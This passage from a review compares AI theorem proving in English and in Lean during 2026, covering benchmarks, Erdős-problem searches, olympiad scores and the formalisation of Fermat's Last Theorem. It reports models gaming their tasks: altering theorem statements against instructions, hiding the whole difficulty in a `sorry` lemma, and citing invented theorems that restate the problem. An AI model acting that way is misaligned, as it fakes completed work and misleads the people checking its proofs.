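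A single textbook step can also be hard to prove in Lean. Together, the standard tactics that Xie and colleagues tried proved only 11.2% of the steps.

### A failed proof, line by line

*MathAdv* includes an attempt by GPT-5.4 at a short problem. Let x be an element of a cyclic group with 15 elements, so x¹⁵ = 1, and suppose that exactly two of x³, x⁵ and x⁹ are equal. The task is to prove that x¹³ has order 3, where the order of an element is the smallest positive power that gives 1.

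The English proof is brief. If x³ = x⁵, then x² = 1, which together with x¹⁵ = 1 forces x = 1. All three powers are then equal, contradicting the assumption. The case x⁵ = x⁹ fails in the same way. So x³ = x⁹, which means x⁶ = 1 and hence x³ = 1. Therefore x¹³ = x, and x has order 3 because x ≠ 1.

GPT-5.4 tried to prove x¹⁵ = 1, then x³ = 1, and then the claim about the order:

- `have h15 : x ^ 15 = 1 := by` states the first fact, which is true.
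- `rw [← hG]` replaces 15 with the number of elements in the group.
- `exact pow_card_eq_one x` cites a real Mathlib theorem, which says that x raised to the size of the group is 1. Lean rejects the line because the theorem infers x from the goal and doesn't accept it as an input. Deleting the final `x` would fix this.
- `have hx3 : x ^ 3 = 1 := by` begins the next claim. Lean reports an unexpected `have` and treats the proof as finished, probably because the indentation doesn't match the lines above.
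- `rcases h with h | h | h` splits the assumption into three cases, one for each pair of powers that might be equal.
- `rcases h with ⟨h35, _⟩` takes the case x³ = x⁵. It keeps that equation under the name `h35` and discards the rest of the assumption, presumably that x⁹ is different.
- `have := congrArg (fun y => y * (x ^ (-3 : ℤ))) h35` multiplies both sides by x⁻³, which gives 1 = x².
- `simp [zpow_natCast, mul_assoc] at this` simplifies the equation.
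- `exact this` offers the result as a proof that x³ = 1, which it isn't. The case is impossible, but showing that requires the part of the assumption that GPT-5.4 discarded.
- `exact orderOf_dvd_of_pow_eq_one hx3` correctly concludes that the order of x divides 3, provided that x³ = 1.

A later step uses `omega` to deduce that the order is exactly 3. This tactic can handle divisibility by a fixed number, as in the proof that 6 divides n³ − n, but not the claim that an unknown number divides 3.

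*MathAdv* attributes the failure to the algebra in the case x³ = x⁵. The algebra is wrong, but Lean's messages concern only the first four lines. A model that could read them would probably have corrected the extra `x` and the indentation within a round or two, and only then found the mathematical mistake.

### Where the proofs are lost

DeepSeek-R1's English draft was wrong on 29 FATE-H problems and 67 FATE-X problems, before any translation into Lean. A wrong argument can't be translated into a valid proof, so these problems lower both the informal and formal scores and don't contribute to the gap between them.

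To see what happened to the other proofs, Jiang and colleagues had Lean experts examine FATE-H attempts whose English draft was correct but whose Lean proof failed. One attempt could contain several kinds of error:

| Error | DeepSeek-R1, 71 attempts | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 39 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misused Mathlib theorems and definitions | 70 | 35 |
| Mistakes with Lean's syntax, types or tactics | 70 | 36 |
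| Changed the file's opening lines or the theorem | 63 | Not counted |
| Left gaps, repeated itself or mismatched brackets | 18 | 19 |
| Lean argument departed from the English one | 0 | 3 |

The models nearly always followed their English argument but failed to express it correctly in Lean. Fixing any one kind of error would have saved few proofs. For example, DeepSeek-R1 altered the opening lines or the theorem in 63 of its 71 attempts, against its instructions. A developer could easily prevent that, but 70 of the 71 attempts invented or misused Mathlib material.

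Invented names are common because Mathlib's naming rules make it easy to guess a plausible name for a theorem that doesn't exist. Models also cite real theorems without naming the part of the library that contains them. Pu and colleagues found that invented names and incomplete proofs were the main causes of failure in analysis too.

Types cause difficulty where ordinary mathematics uses one word for several kinds of object. One Level I problem is to prove that the integral of a function over a set is small whenever the measure (roughly, the size) of the set is small. On paper, both quantities are numbers. In Mathlib, the integral is a real number, but the measure has a separate type that includes infinity, because a set can have infinite measure. A theorem about one type doesn't automatically apply to the other, so the proof has to convert between them and justify the conversion. Pu and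 colleagues report that confusing these two types was the most common type error.

Missing Mathlib material explains less of the measured gap than one might expect, partly because researchers tend to leave out problems they can't state in Lean. The *MathAdv* team put off formalising 23 problems for this reason. One, about curved spaces, needs several definitions that Mathlib lacked, and its usual proof relies on a major theorem, the Bishop–Gromov inequality. Jiang and colleagues instead wrote the missing definitions for 38 of the FATE-X problems. A prover then has to establish basic facts about the new objects, which DeepSeek-R1 seldom tried to do. But every model also failed on the other 62, which needed no new definitions.

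The remaining cause is that English proofs omit details that a formal proof needs. A textbook proof may divide by an expression without saying why it isn't zero, or exchange a limit and an integral without checking the conditions. Models often left such steps as `sorry` or gave them to a general tactic that couldn't prove them. In a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's failures at Level II, Pu and colleagues counted 80 incomplete proofs, far more than any other kind of error. Some of these omissions may hide real mathematical gaps that a grader of the English proof would have forgiven, so it isn't always clear whether the mathematics was wrong or only the translation failed.

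### The effect of tools and 40 turns

Unlike the agentic provers of late 2025, most of the models in these comparisons got no feedback from Lean. They had between 8,192 and about 64,000 tokens per attempt, and a mistake near the top of the file could ruin everything below it. Many were also open models weaker than the best proprietary ones at the time.

ProofBench, a benchmark from the evaluation company Vals AI, tests models under more realistic conditions. A model receives each theorem in English and in Lean. It has up to 40 turns to search Mathlib, run Lean code and read the errors before submitting one proof. The problems come from graduate and advanced undergraduate mathematics, and Lean experts wrote the formal statements.

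In March 2026, Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *FormalProofBench*, reported a best score of 33.5% on 200 problems, by Claude Opus 4.5. The leaderboard of 29 October in Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) uses a private set of 100 problems. These are some of its results:

| System | Solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | $0.56 | 5m 48s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | $0.96 | 5m 51s |
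| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% | $2.70 | 7m 58s |
| Aleph | 100% | $9.35 | 18m 28s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99% | $1.71 | 5m 08s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91% | $0.47 | 8m 16s |
| Kimi K3 | 87% | $1.65 | 34m 31s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | $1.44 | 8m 40s |
| GLM 5.3 | 49% | $2.08 | 42m 23s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | $0.78 | 14m 49s |
| DeepSeek V4 | 16% | $0.14 | 7m 03s |

Two of these models were also tested on ProofGap, without tools. GPT-5.6 Sol proved 21.4% of the whole exercises on ProofGap and 83% of the problems on ProofBench, while Kimi K3 proved 8.9% and 87%, respectively. ProofBench's problems are more advanced, so easier problems are unlikely to explain the higher scores. Token budget probably explains a good deal of the difference. Eight ProofGap attempts allowed at most 65,536 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of 1.26 million on a ProofBench problem, although that figure may include text the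 agent reread on each turn.

Tools weren't enough for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.5% with the same kinds of tools and the same 40 turns, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores only 26%. Vals AI warns that scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable, but a rise from a third of the problems to all of them must largely reflect better models. A controlled experiment in *MathAdv* also found that feedback alone helped only modestly. GPT-5.4's score rose from 9.1% to 13.8% when it received up to three rounds of error messages within the same overall budget. The messages mostly helped it fix small code errors, and the proof often then failed for a deeper reason.

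Some models score low because they use their turns poorly. Nearly all the proofs DeepSeek V4 submits are correct, but it usually runs out of turns before submitting one. Other models spend many turns searching for a theorem that doesn't exist.

A larger budget helped even the top system, Aleph. It proved 99 problems with a limit of $75 each, but failed repeatedly on the remaining one, in algebraic geometry. It then proved that problem for $113 after Vals AI raised the limit to $500.

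ProofBench publishes no scores for English proofs. But three general models and Aleph prove all 100 of its problems in Lean, and no English score could be higher, so they no longer have a gap in solve rate on this set. They may still need more computing time in Lean than in English.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would give one frontier model new problems that it hadn't seen in training, and would meet several other conditions:

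- The model should receive the same information in both forms, including the answer if the formal statement reveals it.
- The English proof should be a task of its own, not a draft for the Lean proof.
- Both forms should have the same budget, at several different levels, and the model should be able to use a computer and revise its work in both.
- Experts should mark the English proofs without knowing which Lean proofs succeeded, and should count only complete ones. If the model writes several, it should have to choose which one to submit.
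- Other experts should check that the formal statements match the English problems.
- The problems should be hard enough that the model fails on some of them in both forms.

No study described here meets all these conditions. Jiang and colleagues used expert markers, but marked drafts and gave the models no tools. Pu and colleagues set the English proofs as a separate task, but relied on a model judge and also withheld tools. *QuantumLean-Bench* tested a frontier model in both forms, but its rubric allows partial credit in Lean. ProofBench gives models tools and a long budget, but only in Lean, and its problems have become too easy for the best models.

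Vals AI has also collected English proofs of its problems and plans to test models with access to them. For models that still fail on some problems, the results would help show how much of the difficulty is in finding a proof and how much is in writing it in Lean.

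## Open research problems in the first half of 2026

Open problems, unlike benchmark problems, have no known answers, so an expert has to read any English proof an AI system offers, and a wrong proof can take as long to read as a correct one. A system that produces five new results along with 200 wrong proofs may take up more of mathematicians' time than it saves. A comparison of English and Lean on open problems therefore has to count the time experts spend reading proofs as well as the problems solved.

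### Precision and yield

Two ratios capture this:

yield = correct results / problems attempted

precision = correct results / proofs a person has to read

Yield is the share of attempted problems that a system solves. Precision is the share of its submitted proofs that are correct, so experts read an average of 1/precision proofs for each correct result. Suppose one system tries 1,000 problems and submits 400 proofs, of which 20 are correct. Its yield is 2% and its precision is 5%, so experts read 20 proofs per correct result. If a second system tries the same problems and submits only 10 proofs, all correct, it has half the yield, but experts read only one proof per correct result.

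Lean improves precision directly, because its kernel rejects invalid proofs before anyone has to read them. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem and that the result is new. Checking the statement usually takes much less time than reading a proof, because a statement may be a few lines long and its proof thousands.

### A formal search through 353 Erdős statements

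The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Volunteers have translated some of them into Lean for a collection called Formal Conjectures. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, on all 353 Erdős statements in the collection in early February 2026. They built four versions of it:

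- The basic agent runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that don't communicate. Each copy edits a Lean file, reads the compiler's errors and tries again. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, the model adds a comment about what it learned, and a new session starts from there.
- A second version can also send unfinished steps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message.
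- A third version keeps a shared collection of partial proofs, so that the copies can build on each other's work.
- The full agent has both additions.

Lean doesn't score partial proofs, so a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, ranks those in the shared collection by plausibility, clarity and novelty, up to seven at a time. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess. It extends the highly rated proofs most often, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The ratings only guide the search, and a finished proof must still pass Lean and a separate check that the agent hasn't altered the theorem or added axioms.

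The full agent solved 9 of the 353 (2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The nine come from seven numbered problems, since they include two parts each of Problems 12 and 741. Two of the nine are variants of the main problem, and someone other than Erdős posed one of those variants. Both parts of Problem 12 had been open for 56 years.

Problem 125, open since 1996, is an example of the mathematics involved. Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let B be the same for base 4. The set A + B contains every sum of a number from A and a number from B. The problem is to determine whether A + B has positive lower density, meaning that the share of numbers up to N that belong to it stays above some fixed positive level as N grows.

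The answer is no. The agent's proof uses a power of 3 and a power of 4 that are almost equal, both close to M, and splits each number in A and B into high and low digits. The low digits add up to at most about M/2 for a number in A and M/3 for a number in B. So if the whole numbers are divided into blocks of length M, the elements of A + B fall only in roughly the first five sixths of each block. The high digits determine the block, and they themselves add up to an element of A + B. The share of A + B up to a large number is therefore at most about five sixths of its share at a smaller scale, and repeating the argument at ever larger scales pushes the share towards zero.

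In one session on this problem, AlphaProof proved every lemma in the agent's plan except the main one about density. The agent split that lemma into smaller ones, and AlphaProof then proved them all.

### Misstated problems and hidden gaps

The first Lean versions of Problems 125 and 741(i) used "density" in a strict sense, which requires a limit to exist. The agent's proofs of these versions exposed the ambiguity. The wording was then changed to lower density in one problem and upper density in the other, and the agent solved both again. Experts therefore had to assess at least 11 proofs for 9 results, a precision of at most 82%, although all 11 were valid proofs of their formal statements.

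Similarly, the agent solved a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that the intended version was about complex-valued functions. A numerical search suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested the agent on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini chose 500 from a pool of 2,649, avoiding famous ones, and translated them into Lean. Eight were dropped because of a Lean upgrade, leaving 492. Because Gemini wrote the formal statements, the agent first had to prove that each definition produced the opening terms of its sequence. This check catches a wrong definition but not a wrong claim about a correctly defined sequence, so people also reviewed the results. They found 44 proofs of correctly stated, previously unproved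 conjectures, or 8.9% of the 492. Without a count of the proofs that failed the review, nobody can calculate what share of the agent's proofs passed.

When the agent failed on an Erdős problem, its best partial proofs often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem, with `sorry` as its proof. It did this despite instructions not to. Other attempts relied on lemmas that the agent described as known results but that don't exist in the literature. In Lean, both kinds of gap stay visible as a `sorry`, so mathematicians don't have to search for them.

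### What the basic agent achieved

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested the other versions on the nine solved problems. With 100 attempts at each problem, the basic agent solved all nine. The full agent cost between a half and a fifth as much as the basic agent on Problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. The results therefore seem to be due mostly to a strong general model with access to Lean's error messages.

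However, the nine problems were chosen because the full agent had solved them, so the result doesn't show what the basic agent would have scored on all 353. It might have missed some of the nine on a normal budget, or solved others that the full agent missed.

### Aletheia's 700 problems in English

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026), the closest informal study, also comes from Google DeepMind. It used Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia writes proofs in English and has a model check them. In December 2025 the team ran it on all 700 problems then marked as open on Bloom's site.

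| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia's verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and about the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

Counting only new results, the yield was 0.7% and the precision 2.4%, so mathematicians read about 42 answers for each one. Specialists closely examined only the 27 answers that remained after a first screening by mathematicians who mostly didn't specialize in the relevant areas.

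The verifier's record looks poor, since more than two thirds of the gradable answers it passed were wrong. But it had a hard job. If a share q of all attempts is correct, and a judge passes every correct attempt and a share a of the wrong ones, the precision of what it passes is

q / (q + (1 − q) × a)

A model judge that works well on benchmarks can still leave experts with mostly wrong proofs to check on open problems, because few of the attempts are correct. On the Erdős problems, 31.5% of the answers that Aletheia's verifier passed were correct. If the 488 answers it didn't pass were all wrong, only about 9% of the attempts were correct, and the verifier passed about 22% of the wrong ones. That is lower than the 38% that Gonzalez and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 Pro on university proofs. On an exam where three quarters of the attempts are correct, a judge with the same error rates as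 Aletheia's verifier would have a precision of 93%.

Misread questions were the other major cause of failure. Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 addressed a question Erdős didn't intend, often a trivial one. Aletheia hadn't received the definitions that Bloom's site uses, so it often chose a different valid meaning of a technical term. Some problems also contained mistakes from the website or from Erdős's papers. Aletheia solved a substantial version of Problem 75 exactly as Erdős had printed it, but the team later learned that the printed version was wrong.

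Feng and colleagues correctly argue that formal verification can't help with misread questions, finding earlier solutions, or ideas that a model reproduces from its training data without credit. But verification would have removed the 137 flawed proofs. If Aletheia had produced the same correct answers in Lean, the share of gradable answers that correctly addressed the intended question would have risen from 6.5% to 21%.

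The new results were also modest. "Open" on Bloom's site roughly means that at least one mathematician looked for a published solution and found none. The team's count of new results fell from nine to five as they searched further, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) later gives it as four. The team judged that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, although people working with AI later extended the solution to Problem 1051 into one. Another of Aletheia's answers, to Problem 397, turned out to solve a variant of a 2012 question from China's olympiad team selection.

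Other researchers combined informal and formal reasoning. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote English proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle translated them into Lean. This allows a proof to be found in English and still be checked formally, provided the translation succeeds. The mathematics was again fairly easy. Kevin Barreto, who helped produce four of these results, says the arguments closely follow earlier human ones.

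### How far the two Erdős studies can be compared

| Search | Attempted | Proofs people assessed | New results | Yield | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős | 353 | At least 11 | 9 | 2.5% | At most 82% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS | 492 | Unknown | 44 | 8.9% | Unknown |
| Aletheia, Erdős | 700 | 212 | 5 | 0.7% | 2.4% |

The formal search had several advantages. It used problems that volunteers had managed to state in Lean, which favours topics that suit Lean, and those volunteers had already done much of the interpretation. It also ran at least two months later on a different model, and the two searches may have had very different budgets.

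The studies also count results differently. Tsoukalas and colleagues count parts and variants of a problem separately. Readers of Bloom's site pointed out that one of their nine results, on Problem 846, follows from an existing argument. A small change to a construction in Erdős's original paper would have settled the two parts of Problem 12. Feng and colleagues might have classed some of these results as already known. The two systems did not succeed on any of the same numbered problems.

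These differences could easily explain the gap in yield, but the gap in precision is harder to explain. Even if experts had rejected 32 Lean proofs instead of the two on record, the formal search's precision would have been 22%, about nine times Aletheia's. Lean also saves more reading than this ratio suggests, because an expert checking a formal result can concentrate on the statement, while Aletheia's readers had to follow whole arguments.

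### First Proof

Erdős problems vary widely in difficulty, and some are open only because few people have tried them. The *First Proof* (2026) project instead used ten problems that had come up in a group of mathematicians' own research and that they had solved but not published. The group released the problems in February 2026. Anyone could enter, and entrants had a week to work on them. The organisers did not grade the answers or check whether people had helped.

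The best-known entries were in English. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, experts judged about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model to be correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia. The assessors disagreed over Aletheia's answer to Problem 8, and OpenAI withdrew its claim to have solved Problem 2 after others examined the proof.

For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves. Each system had 24 hours to work on ten new problems without human help. Thirty specialists refereed the anonymous solutions as they would for a journal, with two or three assigned to each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

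| System | Main model | Submitted | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 |

Technical faults left ProofCouncil without an answer to Problem 6 and disrupted some of Momus's runs. In total, 17 of 39 solutions passed, a precision of 44%, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. That precision is far higher than Aletheia's on the Erdős problems, but each of the ten problems here was known to have an answer with a proof of at most eight pages.

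If a system answers every question, its precision equals its yield, and it can raise its precision only by withholding bad answers. Five of the failed submissions included a statement that they were incomplete. Withholding those five would have given a precision of 50%, since half of the other submissions also failed.

The failures show that referees have to check whether cited theorems exist and are quoted correctly. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the problem itself. AlphaProof Nexus attempted the same evasion in Lean, but here three referees had to discover it. On Problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro misquoted a real theorem as holding everywhere instead of "almost everywhere", which a non-expert could easily miss.

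Referees also debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 or ask for major revisions. The answer relied on a claim that they thought was probably true but couldn't find in the literature, and they spent a lot of time trying to prove it. Every submission received at least two reports, so the project needed at least 78 reports to identify 17 acceptable proofs. Experts did learn something from ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5, which was new to them and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution.

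The rules of the second round required typeset documents in ordinary mathematical prose, so there were no Lean entries to compare directly with the prose ones.

### AxiomProver's conjectures and the unit-distance disproof

Some of the most notable results of these months were on individual problems outside any large test. In February 2026 Axiom announced that AxiomProver had proved several open conjectures. One, by Leonid Fel, concerns numerical semigroups, which are sets of totals that one can make from given coin values. With coins worth 3 and 5, for example, one can make every whole amount except 1, 2, 4 and 7. Fel had proposed a formula that connects these missing amounts to algebraic relations among the coin values. AxiomProver started from an English statement of the conjecture and produced a complete Lean proof.

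Another result settled a number-theoretic hypothesis that Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron had needed for a theorem in geometry. AxiomProver found the argument and proved its central identity in Lean, but people still had to check the steps around it. Neither success shows what share of attempted problems the system solves, because calculating that requires a list of everything it tried.

The most important result of the period was informal. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives n raised to a power slightly above 1, and that power shrinks towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

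In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Its construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number, so the exponent doesn't shrink to 1. According to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a group of mathematicians then simplified the argument and checked it by hand. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin soon obtained an explicit exponent of 1.014114. The best known upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, called the solution "an outstanding achievement" in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026).

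None of AlphaProof Nexus's nine Erdős results is as important as this one. The lack of a formal proof also mattered less than usual, because experts were eager to read a serious attempt on such a famous problem. They would not do the same for hundreds of proofs about obscure problems. The discovery may not have been a fluke of one unreleased model. *Stellar Colosseum* describes a later run in which many Gemini 3.1 Pro agents worked on the problem without internet access and, after 15 rounds, produced a 22-page English draft with the same central idea.

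## Full marks in both forms and formalisation at scale, July to December 2026

After July 2026, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) could no longer show whether formal or informal proof was ahead. The best systems of 2025 had solved five of the six problems, but in 2026 several systems earned all 42 points with proofs in ordinary prose, and a Lean prover reportedly did too. Developers of formal provers turned to much larger projects, such as translating a whole chapter of modern number theory into Lean, and AI companies began to publish new theorems with Lean code attached.

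### Perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad

Contestants sat the IMO in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, and two Chinese companies announced perfect scores for their AI systems the following week. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes dots-note-3.0, a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), as the lightest of a family of three and still in beta. AFP reports that firms received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that it submitted its model's solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading and that nobody was allowed to help the model. Huawei said its system, Celia, also scored 100%, but AFP names no grader for that result. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

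Anthropic describes its grading more fully in the system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on the new model's abilities and risks. Opus 5 worked in English without tools and wrote four independent solutions to each problem. A model wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked the schemes against published solutions. Three models then marked every solution, which counted as correct only if all three agreed. All 24 solutions passed. Human experts also marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 out of 7.

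The human marks support the score of 42, but are weaker evidence about the other 18 solutions. If four of the 24 had been faulty, on four different problems, there is about a one-in-three chance that the experts would have marked none of them, because (3/4)⁴ is about 0.32. The claim that Opus 5 solved every problem on every attempt therefore depends mostly on the model judges.

A unanimous panel is much stricter than a single judge. In the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of faulty proofs. If each of the three judges had that error rate and their errors were independent, all three would accept the same faulty proof only 5.5% of the time. Their errors are probably correlated, since two of the three were Anthropic's own models. But the judges had marking schemes and were judging school-level mathematics, which makes mistakes easier to spot.

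Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math. According to AFP, Das reported that each scored 42 points. Axiom's prover writes its proofs in Lean, so there was presumably a perfect formal score as well as perfect informal ones.

| System | Form | Score | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | Prose | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
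| Celia (Huawei) | Not stated | 42 | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 5 | English | 42 | Three models; human experts for one solution per problem |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in Cline's test | English | 42 | Two models, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Axiom Math's system | Lean, presumably | 42 | Reported by Das |

### The same model with 42 points and with 35

*DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-agent company Cline, describes another set of runs. Cline gave each problem to eight models, whose only tool was for submitting a solution. Two models marked the anonymous proofs using a marking scheme and reference solutions, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 got only 35 points, though it was one of the four systems that scored 42 in Das's test.

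Cline made several attempts with each model and kept the best mark on each problem, which should have raised the scores. The seven-point difference must therefore come from the prompts, the software around the model, chance or the marking. It is as large as the difference between the best score of 2025 and a perfect score.

Partial credit also greatly affected Cline's results. The last column of this table counts only complete solutions, as a Lean checker would.

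| Model | Points | Problems with full marks | Points from those problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 5 | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 4 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 3 | 21 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 3 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 16 | 1 | 7 |

The cutoff for a gold medal was 29 points. Six of the eight models reached it, but only two would have done so if only complete solutions had counted. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model in Cline's headline, solved the same three problems as GLM 5.2 and earned its extra nine points for incomplete solutions to the other three.

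Claude Fable 5's 41 points show the opposite problem with an all-or-nothing count. A mark of 6 out of 7 usually means a small slip in a sound proof. A Lean prover would have received an error message and had a chance to fix the slip.

### What full marks leave unmeasured

Once systems score 42 in both forms, their formal and informal solve rates on this exam are equal. But six problems are too few to measure reliability. A system with a 90% chance of solving each problem gets all six right 53% of the time, and one with a 99% chance does so 94% of the time. Two systems with perfect scores can therefore differ tenfold in how likely they are to fail a given problem.

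Repeated attempts give a better idea of a model's reliability. If the panel was right to mark all 24 of Opus 5's solutions correct, the model's success rate on problems like these is probably above 88%, since a model with that rate would get 24 out of 24 only about 5% of the time. A similar series of attempts in Lean, with the same model and budget, would show whether the model is as reliable when it writes formal proofs.

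Two perfect scores can still involve very different budgets and amounts of human help. AxiomProver has started from English before, with Fel's conjecture, but a perfect score in Lean alone isn't enough to tell whether a person or a model did the translation.

A harder exam is needed to find any remaining difference in what the two forms can achieve. For formal proof, several now exist.

### Lean Eval moves from textbook theorems to research papers

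Lean Eval is a public benchmark of difficult theorems to prove in Lean. According to its introduction on the Lean website, stating a problem should require few definitions beyond those in Mathlib, perhaps a page. Problems should be hard but usually not open, and preferably have a published informal proof. The organiser hoped that the public models of the time would be unable to solve most of the first set.

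Anyone can submit a solution. It is scored only on whether it passes comparator, so a proof can be unreadable, badly organised or a million lines long. Harmonic's Aristotle is at a disadvantage because the organiser used it to prepare many of the problems and usually dropped any that it could solve with one query.

On 1 June, ByteDance's Seed Prover led the Lean leaderboard with 45 problems solved, apparently out of 112. By 23 November, AxiomProver led with 264, apparently out of 304. If those totals are right, the top score rose from 40% to 87%, but the percentages are not directly comparable because the problem set had nearly tripled in size. The leaderboard also sets no common limit on computing, so a high rank may partly reflect how much computing a company was willing to use.

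The theorems themselves give a better sense of the change. In June, Seed Prover's list included many results from university textbooks, such as Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and the existence of Nash equilibria in games. AxiomProver's list in November included major research results, both old and recent:

- The Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved in 2025. It concerns sets that contain a line segment of length one in every direction, and says that such a set must be fully three-dimensional, even if its volume is zero.
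- Milnor's exotic sphere, a discovery from 1956. It is a seven-dimensional shape that one can deform continuously into an ordinary sphere, but not smoothly.
- A method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in a time proportional to n log n. The formal statement requires a machine in a precisely defined model of computation, with a proof of how many steps it takes.

In some problems, the prover has to write definitions as well as proofs. In one, it must define the Jacobian of a curve, an object that turns questions about points on the curve into questions about a kind of addition. The Lean file contains `sorry` in place of the definition, followed by theorems that the object has to satisfy. Under the most important theorem, any suitable map from the curve to an object of the same general kind must pass through the Jacobian in exactly one way, which largely determines what the prover has to build.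 AxiomProver supplied both the definition and the proofs.

It did something similar for the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Here the prover had to supply a set of maps from parts of the sphere to three-dimensional complex space, then prove that they fit together in the required way. The board lists a solution by AxiomProver. Lean Eval's selection favours problems with a public informal solution, so the idea may have originated outside Lean.

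In October 2025, Kevin Buzzard named missing definitions as the main weakness of Lean provers. The Jacobian problem tests that weakness directly, and a prover can now overcome it. But Lean Eval mainly measures how well systems write known mathematics in Lean, because most of its theorems have published proofs that a model may have read. It provides much weaker evidence about their ability to find proofs.

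### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The largest formal proof of the year also started from known mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles closed it after a year, with help from Richard Taylor. In 2024, Buzzard began a multi-year community project to write a proof in Lean.

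On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a complete one. The argument has four main stages:

1. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p. From these numbers one can define an elliptic curve, the Frey curve, with very unusual properties.
2. A theorem of Barry Mazur shows that a certain system of symmetries attached to the curve cannot split into simpler parts.
3. The work of Wiles and Taylor shows that the curve is modular, which means that it corresponds to a highly symmetric function called a modular form.
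4. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then produces a modular form of a very simple kind. No such form exists, so the original numbers can't exist either.

Each stage relies on decades of earlier research, most of which Mathlib didn't contain. Claude therefore had to formalise large parts of algebra, geometry and number theory before it could state some of the steps.

The first attempts failed. Many Claude agents worked in parallel, and after some early success they lost track of each other's work and stopped cooperating effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform from a Columbia University group led by Tianyi Peng, who is also an Anthropic researcher. The eleven days count from the start of that run on 7 August. Code from the failed attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated lines, so the whole effort took somewhat longer than eleven days.

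### A shared graph of statements

Prove2Me stores the project as a graph. Each node, or card, contains one theorem statement, along with a proof once the platform has accepted one. Links show which theorems depend on which others. An agent can look at the graph to find a statement that still needs a proof, so it doesn't have to remember the state of the entire project.

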